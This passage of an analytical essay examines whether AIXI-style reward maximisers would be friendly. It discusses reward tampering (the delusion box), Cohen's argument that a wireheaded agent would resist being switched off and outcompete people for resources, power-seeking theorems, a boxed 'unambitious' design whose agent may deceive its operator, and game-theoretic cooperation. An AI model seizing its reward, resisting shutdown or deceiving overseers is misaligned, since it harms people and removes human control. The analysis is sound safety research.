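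Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them are rigorous theorems. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued before them that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

Hutter's guess and the delusion box conflict less than they seem to, because Hutter assumes that hacking the reward system is deadly, while Ring and Orseau's agents are at first immortal and have nothing to lose. Tampering with one's reward is often called wireheading, and Hutter compares it with taking drugs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions the real precedent, a 1954 experiment in which researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. But Ring and Orseau point out that the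 reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug user, does not lose its ability to reason or receive information, so it could still look after itself. If capturing the reward signal would kill it, AIXI would refrain, as Hutter says, but it would also have a reason to look for a way to capture the signal and survive.

Hutter seems to have changed his mind, since he co-wrote the 2022 paper. A forum post, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, also describes a talk in which he draws on a theorem that an unconstrained artificial general intelligence would inevitably wirehead. The post is only a listener's summary, and I would not put much weight on the word "inevitably", but it fits the paper better than it fits his 2012 guess.

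### Could an agent with a captured reward be harmless?

Wireheading may seem to solve the problem. Like an addict with an unlimited supply, who might just lie on the sofa, an agent that receives the maximum reward in every cycle may seem to have no reason to bother anyone, because it cannot get any more reward per cycle.

One of the podcast's hosts similarly suggested that it should be easier for the agent to change a line of its own code than to take over the world. Cohen answered that this would not be enough, because someone would notice and switch the agent off, perhaps the next day, and it would lose all later rewards. Even an agent that already gets the maximum reward therefore has an incentive to make sure that this continues.

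Cohen also denies that the agent would stop once it is fairly safe. Suppose it expects 1 unit of reward a year for a million years, and there is a one-in-a-million risk that something, such as a comet, destroys everything at the start. Reducing this risk to one in ten million is worth

$$(10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \times 10^{6} = 0.9 \text{ units.}$$

That is a small part of a total of a million, but it doesn't have to outweigh any cost of effort or energy, because AIXI's formula contains no such cost apart from lost reward. People, by contrast, get tired and have other things to do. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* states that, under the paper's assumptions, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

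I think this answers the picture of the agent as an addict, but does not quite show that it would attack anyone. Ring and Orseau say their goal-seeking agent might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only eliminating threats is harmful in itself. Cohen also says that once an agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, untried actions become less attractive because something might go wrong. He uses this to explain why the agent would not take its own computer apart, but it seems to apply to a war against humanity as well. If people have a 0.1% chance of ever interrupting the signal and a war has a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent should leave them alone, but it should fight if those chances are reversed.

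So an agent that has captured its reward would harm people if they endanger the signal more than trying to get rid of them would, or if they use resources that the agent could safely take and use to reduce some other danger. Neither condition obviously holds for an agent only slightly stronger than people, but a vastly stronger one might be able to take everything at almost no risk, and then even a tiny gain in security would be enough reason to do so.

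Using somewhat less advanced reward maximisers to guard the most advanced one may not help. Cohen expects the strongest agent to offer the guards maximal reward forever if they do not interfere, and he sees no reason for them to refuse, since reward is all they want. He also expects two equally strong agents to cooperate. Most of what protects one agent's reward signal, such as a defence against comets, also protects the other's, so they can share these protections and exclude people. The inhabitants of Hutter's virtual society are roughly equals, so they too might treat each other very well, and an observer who looked only at how they did so would call them friendly.

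### When the agent avoids death

The argument so far assumes that the agent wants to keep existing. Designers do not have to build in this desire as a separate goal, but it does not follow from reward maximisation alone.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make their agents mortal by placing the agents' code in the environment, where something else can overwrite it. They define a survival agent, which gets 1 unit of utility for every cycle in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In one special case, the reward-seeking agent's code can only stay intact or turn into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. With the delusion box, the intact agent can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle. It therefore gets the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, so its utility is identical to the survival agent's. If both agents know their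 environment, they behave in the same way. Ring and Orseau expect the same of agents that still have to learn.

Here too, survival does not always require aggression. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments a survival agent stops exploring altogether. If it thinks, even for a single step, that an action is likely enough to lead to its deletion, it never tries that action again, so it might never discover that the danger has passed.

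Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that an agent's wish to survive depends on the sign of its rewards, which looks like a mere convention. Some of AIXI's candidate programs eventually stop producing outputs, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no further inputs and take no further actions. They prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state in which it gets a reward of 0 forever.

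If an agent would receive 0.3 units of reward in each of its 10 remaining cycles, life is worth 3 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each cycle worth −0.7 and life worth −7, while death is still worth 0, so the agent will kill itself if it can. In most reinforcement learning problems, subtracting a constant does not change which option is best, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it does not lower the value of death, because the agent receives no reward after death.

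The corresponding theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and can choose an action that causes its certain, immediate death. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids this action as long as some alternative has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes the action.

If rewards range from −1 to 0, the best an agent can get by capturing the signal is 0 in every cycle, which is also what it gets by dying, so it has no reason to build a fortress if it can die at once. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that it is hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. Anyone who tried to keep such an agent running would also be an obstacle to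 it.

Martin and colleagues prove that, given the actions AIXI actually takes, its estimate of its probability of dying goes to zero over time, whatever the real risk. This happens because AIXI does not know its environment and can learn only from the cycles it survives. Suppose it begins with two equally probable hypotheses, which differ only in that it is perfectly safe on one and has a 50% chance of dying in each cycle on the other. After it has survived 10 cycles, it will consider the risky hypothesis 1,024 times less probable than the safe one, even if the risky one is true. Only its death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and it cannot learn from that.

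AIXI would not necessarily consider itself immortal. If it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe and may go on believing that the fall would kill it. But an AIXI that had survived several attempts to switch it off would worry less about the next one, which does not fit well with the view that it would never stop improving its defences. Presumably it would still guard against people who might reduce its reward without killing it, because it can learn from experiencing such losses.

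Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave this way, since the agents they study are incomputable and real ones may differ. But their result refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser will want to survive, because one that receives negative rewards may want to die.

### Power-seeking in general

Many writers on AI risk make a broader claim, usually called instrumental convergence, that an agent will probably find it useful to survive, acquire resources and prevent interference, whatever it ultimately wants. The computer scientist Alex Turner and his co-authors proved theorems that support a version of this claim.

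The basic idea is a counting argument. Suppose an agent can either die, which leads to one final outcome, or live, which allows it to reach either of two others. Death comes first in two of the six possible rankings of these outcomes, so an agent that cares only about the final outcome would prefer living in the other four, or two thirds of the total. If living gave access to 99 outcomes, the agent would prefer it in 99% of the possible rankings. The theorems extend this to more complicated environments with suitable symmetries. For most reward functions, the best policy keeps more options open, at least if the agent is sufficiently far-sighted. A short-sighted agent may prefer a small reward soon to a wide choice later.

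Designers do not draw reward functions at random, so the proportion of all possible functions that favour survival is not the probability that a particular agent will seek to survive. Similarly, the fact that most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses is little help in predicting what a builder will produce. To infer the probability from the proportion, one would need to argue that the process that gives an agent its goal resembles a random draw in the relevant respect.

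The count also depends on what the goals are about. Suppose a goal can rank complete histories, including every action the agent takes, and each first move leaves the same number of possible histories. Then the argument no longer gives an advantage to moves that keep outcomes open.

Having more options is also different from taking options away from others. A Pac-Man player has to avoid the ghosts to stay alive, which is useful on most reward functions, but it does not follow that the player would exterminate the ghosts if the game allowed it. The theorems imply harm only if we add that the options are scarce, that others hold or threaten them, and that the agent can take them at an acceptable risk. The captured-reward argument needed much the same additional facts.

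For pure reward maximisers, the theorems are less important than they may seem, since we already know what such an agent wants. Cohen argues directly from this goal, without counting other possible goals. The death results show why this is better. An agent whose rewards are all negative may want to die, even though most other reward functions would have made it want to live.

### An unambitious agent

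If the danger comes from an incentive, one can try to build a reward maximiser without it. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter propose such a design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They explain that people can steer a reinforcement learning agent towards a task if solving it brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. This condition fails if the agent could get more reward by capturing the reward signal. Their agent still maximises reward, but its situation is meant to ensure that power over the outside world would not bring it any.

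In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes a set-up in which the agent shares a sealed enclosure with a human operator and can only display text. The operator asks questions, reads the answers and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves, and the agent assigns no value to anything that happens afterwards. The operator can tell everyone else what they have learned before a new episode begins. The agent may learn from all earlier episodes, but it maximises only the reward in the present one.

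Neither isolation nor a short horizon would be enough on its own. If an isolated agent cared about later rewards, it could persuade the operator to act on its behalf after leaving. If an agent cared only about the next hour but could act freely in the world, it might interfere with the clock that ends the hour. Cohen points out that the question is then how long it takes to break a clock, which is presumably much less time than conquering the world would take.

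The design therefore depends on several conditions:

- The agent must be unable to influence the world outside during an episode. Cohen suggests monitoring the enclosure and ending the episode early if information might leak out.
- The episode must end before the operator can act on anything outside, and the agent must count only the rewards it receives up to that point.
- The agent must come to believe this. Even with the right goal, it might entertain a hypothesis on which its rewards inside the room somehow depend on events outside, and it would then have a reason to influence them. "Asymptotically" in the title indicates that the guarantee concerns what happens in the long run, as the agent learns.

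If these conditions hold, Cohen's fifth assumption fails, because nothing the agent can do would secure its reward against the rest of the world. The agent is still an egoist, and it will flatter or deceive the operator if that brings more reward than giving true answers. Cohen accepts this and says that the damage would be limited to the operator's brain, so people could keep adjusting the system without risking everyone's lives.

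The drawback is that the agent can be useful only through what one person can understand. It may help design a machine or find a proof, but it cannot run a factory or walk around in society like Hutter's robot.

For agents that do act in the world, Cohen has worked on pessimism instead. An idealised pessimistic agent considers many models that fit its past observations reasonably well, and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward for it. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a bad result for any radically new plan, such as killing everyone. The agent would then avoid the plan even if it had no concern for the victims. The same caution could make it reject new plans that would greatly benefit people.

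## The view that it would be friendly because cooperation pays

An agent that cannot safely seize its reward has to live with others who can help or harm it. Hutter's phrase "altruism as extended ego(t)ism" may then mean only that helping others is the best long-run policy for oneself. On this reading, the agent's *w* stays at zero and it is friendly only in its behaviour.

The idea comes from biology and political science. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed a theory of reciprocal altruism to explain why animals sometimes help unrelated animals. Natural selection can favour an animal that helps another a lot while losing little itself, if the two meet often and the other is likely to return the favour. Trivers also suggested that human emotions such as gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved to regulate these exchanges. If he is right, evolution made people cooperate partly by making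 them care about each other, whereas AIXI would have to cooperate from calculation alone.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit for tat won, and it won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the first result. It never scores more than its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It did well overall because it scored highly with programs that cooperated, and the others could not exploit it for long.

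### How patient the agent must be

With the payoffs used so far, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the game has no fixed end and a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and it can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.

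Let the partner play "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. An agent that defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

Tit for tat is more forgiving, but the threshold is the same. An agent that defects once and then cooperates again gets 4 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains 1 now and loses 3γ in the next round.

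This does not require much patience. If γ is the probability of another round, a value of 1/3 means the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the lone defector got 5 instead of 4, as in Axelrod's tournaments, the threshold against grim trigger would be 1/2.

One third is also the value of *w* above which an altruist cooperates in a single round. The thresholds match because, with these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit and gives the partner 3, whatever the partner does. An altruist values the partner's 3 units at 3*w*. An egoist who faces tit for tat gets 3 units back one round later, when they are worth 3γ. So a partner who reciprocates makes the egoist act as if it gave the partner's good a weight of γ, and a patient egoist can look very altruistic. This is probably the best reading of Hutter's phrase if the agent's motive does not change.

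If the partner returns the favour only with probability *p*, the weight a reward maximiser gives to the partner's benefit falls to *p*γ, where γ is its discount factor. The weight falls to zero for partners too weak to return a favour or punish a defection.

### A known last round

AIXI does not discount its rewards, but its lifetime ends with cycle *m*. A prisoner's dilemma in that last cycle has no later rounds, so AIXI defects.

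Two such agents may never cooperate, because each reasons backwards from the last round. Suppose both will die after round 1,000 and each is certain that the other reasons as it does. Both will defect in round 1,000 whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round 999 can then affect the last round, so they defect in round 999 too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. They earn 1,000 units each instead of the 3,000 they would have earned by always cooperating.

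This argument works only if AIXI is very certain, which it usually isn't. Suppose *n* rounds remain, and AIXI thinks its partner plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. AIXI can cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating only if its partner did the same, and defect in the last round.

| | Against grim trigger | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Start by cooperating** | 3*n* + 1 | *n* − 1 |
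| **Always defect** | *n* + 3 | *n* |

With *n* rounds left, starting with cooperation is better if *p* is greater than 1/(2*n* − 1), which is about 5% for 10 rounds and 0.05% for 1,000. Under AIXI's weights, if the program for grim trigger is 10 bits longer than the program for constant defection, cooperation is still better with 514 or more rounds left. A long-lived AIXI should therefore try cooperation unless it is almost sure that the other player won't cooperate in return.

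Cooperation may still fail near the end of AIXI's life. Against grim trigger, AIXI defects only in the last round. But a partner who sees the end coming does best to defect one round earlier, AIXI does better still by defecting a round before that, and cooperation may break down some rounds before the end. This could not happen in Axelrod's second tournament, because the players did not know which round would be the last. AIXI has no such uncertainty about its own lifetime, because its formula contains *m*. Outside the toy game, the harm it can do to others in its last cycles may be much worse than a loss of 3 units.

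### What a small relative of AIXI learned

Experiments can partly answer whether a selfish learner finds cooperation by itself. Poland and Hutter let a restricted Bayesian agent play repeated games without telling it the payoffs or its partner's strategy. Unlike AIXI, this agent assumes that the partner's next move depends only on what each of them did in the last round. For each of the four possible combinations of last-round moves, it estimates the probability that the partner will cooperate next as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of times that combination has occurred and k is the number of times the partner then cooperated. If the partner cooperated all eight times, the estimate is 9/10.

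The version whose planning depth counted down from eight and then restarted worked best, because it could carry out a plan it had begun. Poland and Hutter made the agent treat an unrealistically high payoff as possible until it knew the real ones, so that it would explore enough. The matches lasted 100 rounds, or 20,000 if a slower learner took part.

| Partner in the prisoner's dilemma | What the agent learned |
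|---|---|
| Random player | To defect constantly |
| Tit for tat | To cooperate |
| Two tit for tat (defects at first, cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row) | To cooperate |
| Three tit for tat (the same, but with three moves in a row) | Not to cooperate |
| An exact copy | Not to cooperate, as both always made the same move |
| The same agent with another planning depth | Not to cooperate, and neither did the partner |

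The successes came after only a few exploratory moves. The agent had no built-in preference for cooperation, and its only goal was its own payoff. That goal also led it to defect constantly against the random player, which does not respond to cooperation.

The agent lost most of the available reward by failing to cooperate with three tit for tat. An agent that cooperates from the start gets nothing for three rounds and then 3 units per round, for a total of 291 over 100 rounds, while constant defection earns 100. If the agent knew its partner, planning eight rounds ahead would be enough, because it could earn 16 units in that time instead of 8. But it does not know its partner, and Poland and Hutter explain that it considers a long run of unrewarded cooperation too unlikely to succeed to be worth trying.

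In a simplified calculation, this depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the partner either plays three tit for tat or always defects. The agent has to cooperate for four rounds to find out which, since it chooses its fourth move before seeing the partner's. With *n* rounds to go, cooperating for those four rounds raises the agent's expected reward if the probability of three tit for tat is above 2/(*n* − 2). This is 33% for *n* = 8, but only 0.2% for *n* = 1,000.

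AIXI plans to the end of its life, and its hypotheses include three tit for tat itself, so the agent's failure is weak evidence that AIXI would fail. The agent's success with tit for tat is better evidence that AIXI would succeed, because AIXI has all the abilities this required. However, an unfortunate choice of universal prior could still prevent AIXI from trying cooperation. Poland and Hutter expected their restricted agents to give a good indication of how universal learners behave, because they had not tailored the hypotheses to these games. Their expectation seems reasonable for easy partners, but less so for hard ones.

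The matches between copies are harder to interpret. Two identical agents in identical positions always make the same move, so only mutual cooperation (3 each) and mutual defection (1 each) can occur. But each agent treats its partner's move as independent of its own, so defecting always looks better in the current round. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* would take their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Poland and Hutter's agents could not do this, and making them less alike did not help.

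### Stag Hunt and Chicken

The prisoner's dilemma is only one kind of social situation. Poland and Hutter also tried games with other payoffs, listed below from the agent's point of view.

| | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or chase rabbits separately. A hunter whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, even in a single round, so the only obstacle is mistrust. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to join in.

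The agent did worse in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, although one might expect it to find cooperation more easily here. With a planning depth of eight, it did not learn to cooperate with two tit for tat, as it had in the prisoner's dilemma. With a depth of nine, it learned to cooperate with two tit for tat but not with three tit for tat. Poland and Hutter attribute this to chasing rabbits already being quite rewarding, which makes exploration less attractive. A selfish agent may therefore miss a better arrangement because its current one is good enough.

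In Chicken, neither player wants to give way. Poland and Hutter's version has two co-authors who each hope the other will do the work. The pair does best by taking turns, which earns each player 2.5 per round on average, compared with 2 if both always cooperate. One player does best when they always defect and the other cooperates.

The agent quickly adapted to a partner who took turns. Against a stubborn partner, who cooperated only after the agent had defected three times in a row, the agent gave in and did the work. Against a less stubborn partner, who gave way after two defections, the agent came to defect every time. When two of these agents played each other, one planning eight rounds ahead and the other nine, the one that planned further ahead came to dominate.

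So the same agent cooperates with a partner that plays tit for tat, submits to a bully and bullies a pushover. Each response makes sense for an agent that wants reward and has to act on what it has learned about its partner. At most, the agent is friendly to particular partners.

Poland and Hutter compared the Bayesian agent with a different learner, which chooses among 16 simple strategies, tries each for a while and keeps exploring. This learner also learned to cooperate with three tit for tat, but much more slowly. When it played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself or against the Bayesian agent, the pair usually ended up defecting. In Stag Hunt the same pairings reached mutual cooperation in almost half of the matches. Two learners often seem to miss the cooperation that one learner can reach with a partner whose strategy is fixed.

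### When each player is learning about the other

Tit for tat never changes its strategy, so an agent can learn the strategy and respond to it. Two learners playing each other face a harder task, because what each will do depends on what it believes about the other.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about this case in 1993. In their model, the players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees all the moves, and always does what is best given its beliefs about the others' strategies. Each also gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do, which Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth". Under these conditions, the players eventually come as close as one likes to playing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

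The grain of truth is hard to provide. Suppose each player considers a set of strategies possible for the other. The best response to these beliefs must also be in the set, since the other player may be using it. But working out a best response to every strategy in a set typically takes more computing power than any strategy in the set requires. This is the general form of the difficulty with two AIXIs. Hutter considered it the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems.

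One small set of strategies contains the best response to any mixture of its members. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit for tat removes this property, because the best response may then lie outside the set.

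Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including those that use the same oracle. A program can query, for example, whether another program will output 1 with a probability above one half. Such queries can create paradoxes. If a program queries which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produces the other, any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox in such cases by answering at random, with equal chances, so that both outputs are equally likely.

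The oracle lets two agents predict each other without getting stuck in an endless loop of simulating each other. The resulting set of strategies contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. No computer can run the oracle exactly. A program can approximate it more and more closely, but there is no way to know how close the approximation is at any point.

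Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to such agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier paper had neither proved this nor constructed the required set of strategies, and they supplied both. They also showed that the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian. They caution that equilibria arise naturally in this way only insofar as it is natural to give all players the same oracle. The theorem is also limited to a relative of AIXI, since the original has no oracle and lives for a finite time.

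The players must also know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give a counterexample using matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and could win every time by always playing heads. But if both have dogmatic priors that make them expect zero reward forever after any deviation, neither will ever try anything else.

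Agents that explore more do not get stuck like this. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues show that such agents come close to best responses in any computable game, even if at first they do not know that other players exist. But their extra exploration does not maximise expected reward by their own beliefs, so in this respect they are not pure reward maximisers.

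### Why an equilibrium need not be friendly

These theorems show only that the players will end up in an equilibrium, which does not guarantee that selfish agents will get along. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because the best response to a partner who will defect whatever happens is to defect.

Leike and colleagues say that two players who learn within the small set of strategies above end up either cooperating forever or, after some finite time, defecting forever. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs.

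Suppose both players are almost certain that the other will start to defect in round 10. Each then does best to defect in round 9, while still expecting the other to cooperate. So both defect in round 9, and from then on each correctly expects the other to defect forever. They lose 2 units per round compared with mutual cooperation, and neither can change this alone. This happens even though both are egoists with unlimited patience for planning who reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

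Some mistrust is harmless. Suppose a partner from this set will certainly cooperate in the present round, and will defect of its own accord in the next one with probability *d*. Defecting now is worth 4 + γ over the two rounds. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round is worth 3 + γ(4 − 3*d*). Cooperating for at least one more round therefore pays whenever

$$d < 1 - \frac{1}{3\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should keep cooperating even if it thinks there is a 60% chance of betrayal in the next round, but at 1/3 it should do so only if it is certain it won't be betrayed.

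There are also equilibria in which one player exploits the other. Suppose player A defects in every second round, player B always cooperates, and both know that any departure from this pattern will lead to mutual defection forever. A then gets 3.5 units per round on average and B gets 1.5. This is a bad deal for B, but it is better than the 1 unit per round from mutual defection, and B will accept it if its discount factor is 0.8. Game theorists have long known that repeated games with patient players have many equilibria, ranging from fair cooperation to arrangements that leave one side barely better off than under mutual defection.

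So whether AIXI and its neighbours would cooperate depends on what they expect of each other at the beginning, and can't be inferred from their intelligence or selfishness. AIXI's initial expectations are set by the lengths of programs on the universal machine its designer chose. People who live with such an agent might be able to influence its expectations by being reliably cooperative from the start, as tit for tat is. This should work better the longer the agent expects to live.

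### When the partner is willing but hard to read

Even a common interest does not guarantee cooperation. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose one of *N* options in every round. Alice gets 1 unit if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. She knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy.

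Some partners are hopeless because they never forgive a wrong first move. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require Bob to be forgiving: whatever has happened so far, if Alice sticks to one option from now on, her average payoff will approach a fixed value that depends only on this option. She could find the best option if she knew how long to test each one. Their theorem implies that she cannot know this in general. For any learning method she might use, there is a forgiving Bob with whom her average payoff stays below that of the best option. The guaranteed gap is just under

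$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.06 units per round with three options and 0.32 with ten.

The proof designs Bob's strategy around Alice's learning method. If she eventually settles on one option, Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. He then matches only the option she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. If she never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each option and starts to match her only after that time, so she nearly always switches too early. Poland and Hutter's slow learner never stops exploring, so the result applies to it. For methods that may either settle or keep exploring, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions.

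A Bob designed to frustrate one particular Alice is a contrived partner. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would not apply to him, since it assumes that both players act rationally on their beliefs. If Alice's method isn't guaranteed to settle down, Bob's strategy may also be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

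The underlying problem can arise with ordinary partners, though. Suppose Bob responds to the average of all Alice's past moves. If she has chosen option 1 for 1,000 rounds and then switches to option 2, he takes about another 1,000 rounds to follow, and this delay grows the longer they have played. If she gives up after 500 rounds of option 2, she will wrongly conclude that it does not work.

In this game Alice gains nothing by harming Bob, so selfishness doesn't prevent her from cooperating. But an egoist that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so has to learn that it benefits. This is much easier with a partner that plays a strategy like tit for tat, because the partner responds in the next round.

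## The view that it would treat others as part of itself

Hutter's phrase "altruism as extended ego(t)ism" can also be read more literally, to mean that the self an agent serves extends beyond one body. An agent that regarded relatives, copies or like-minded agents as parts of itself, rather than as others to exchange favours with, might help them without expecting anything back.

### Kin

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why animals often help their relatives at their own expense. A gene that makes its carrier helpful can spread if the help goes to others who probably carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when

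$$rB > C.$$

Here *C* is what the helper loses and *B* is what the recipient gains, both measured in offspring. The relatedness *r* is roughly the probability that the recipient has inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for clones.

If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were offspring, selection would favour cooperation between relatives whose relatedness, *r*, is above 1/3, which includes full siblings but not cousins. The threshold is the same as for an altruist's *w*, because *r* has the same role in Hamilton's rule as *w* has in the altruist's decision.

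The rule describes which genes spread, not what animals want. A mother who feeds her young knows nothing about relatedness and may well care about them for their own sake, so selection among genes can produce animals with altruistic motives. AIXI's goal comes from its formula and not from selection, so a sibling would matter to it no more than a stranger would.

Agents in Hutter's virtual society can copy themselves, so selection could affect which kinds become common. Hutter says that in worlds shaped by evolution, the ability to survive and replicate is a key trait of intelligence. Copies of a program have an *r* of 1. Suppose one kind of program gives up a unit of computing power whenever this brings a copy of itself three units. If most of the help reaches copies, this kind should multiply faster than programs that keep all their computing power. Evolution might then favour agents that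 value their copies' success, rather than the pure reward maximisers Hutter expects. The two could still coincide if each agent's reward rose whenever its copies did well.

### Does a copy's reward count?

Hutter's guess that AIXI would copy itself depends on whether AIXI believes the copies would serve its own goals. They might not, because although a copy has the same formula and memories as the original, each has its own input channel and adds up only the rewards that arrive there. The original treats the copy like any other agent, with a *w* of zero, and the copy is just as indifferent to the original. If only the first to reach a button gets a reward, they will race for it. An AIXI that wants a loyal helper should probably build a machine with a different goal, such as maximising the original's reward.

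Things look different before the copying. Each of AIXI's hypotheses has to predict a single stream of inputs, so a program that describes a world with two copies must also specify which copy's inputs AIXI will receive. If both specifications are equally long, AIXI expects to be either copy with probability 1/2. (This ignores the difficulty that AIXI's hypotheses cannot contain an exact AIXI.)

Suppose that afterwards the agent in the original hardware can give up 1 unit so that the one in the new hardware gets 3. Before the copying, a device that forces the first agent to help is worth

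$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 1 \text{ unit}$$

to AIXI, so it would pay up to that much to install one. Without the device, the agent in the original hardware will keep its unit as soon as it knows which of the two it is. AIXI cares about both copies only as long as it might turn out to be either of them, and this is still a concern for its own future reward.

The result also depends on the lengths of the programs. If "stay with the original hardware" is two bits shorter than "move to the new hardware", AIXI assigns probability 0.8 to staying. The device is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 units, so AIXI would not want it even for free.

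Hutter believes that a person's identity survives uploading to a computer, and that consciousness survives duplication. Someone who shares this view may feel that a copy's good is their own good, but AIXI's formula contains no such judgement. Hutter also expects copying to make life less valuable. A virtual person might take part in a dangerous activity because, at worst, a backup from yesterday would take over. He adds that it may become ethically acceptable to freeze or even kill AI systems if they are abundant or have backups. Easy copying might therefore make agents more careless with each other's lives.

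### When a choice is evidence about others

Copies may have a reason to cooperate even if neither cares about the other. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, discuss an agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with proof that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. If the agent takes into account that both will make the same move, it will cooperate out of self-interest.

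AIXI's hypotheses describe only how the environment responds to its actions. An embedded agent's hypotheses are whole universes, which produce the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent can therefore learn about the universe from what it does. When it considers an action *a*, it changes the weight of each universe λ to

$$w(\lambda \mid a) = \frac{w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

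Here λ(*a*) is the probability of the action in that universe. The denominator ρ(*a*) is the average of this probability over all universes, which is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. The agent repeats the calculation for every available action, predicts the rewards with the new weights and picks the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose the agent considers four universes possible before a single round of the game.

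| Universe | Initial weight | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units and defecting is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so the agent cooperates. More generally, if the partner matches the agent's choice with probability *p*, cooperating is better when

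$$3p > p + 4(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{2}{3}.$$

(Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, for which the threshold is 3/4.)

By cooperating, the agent raises its estimate of the probability that the partner cooperates from 1 − *p* to *p*, an increase of 2*p* − 1. The agent gains 3 units if the partner cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself, so it expects to benefit from cooperating if 2*p* − 1 is above the familiar value of 1/3. The agent acts as if it gave the partner's good a weight of 2*p* − 1, although its *w* is zero.

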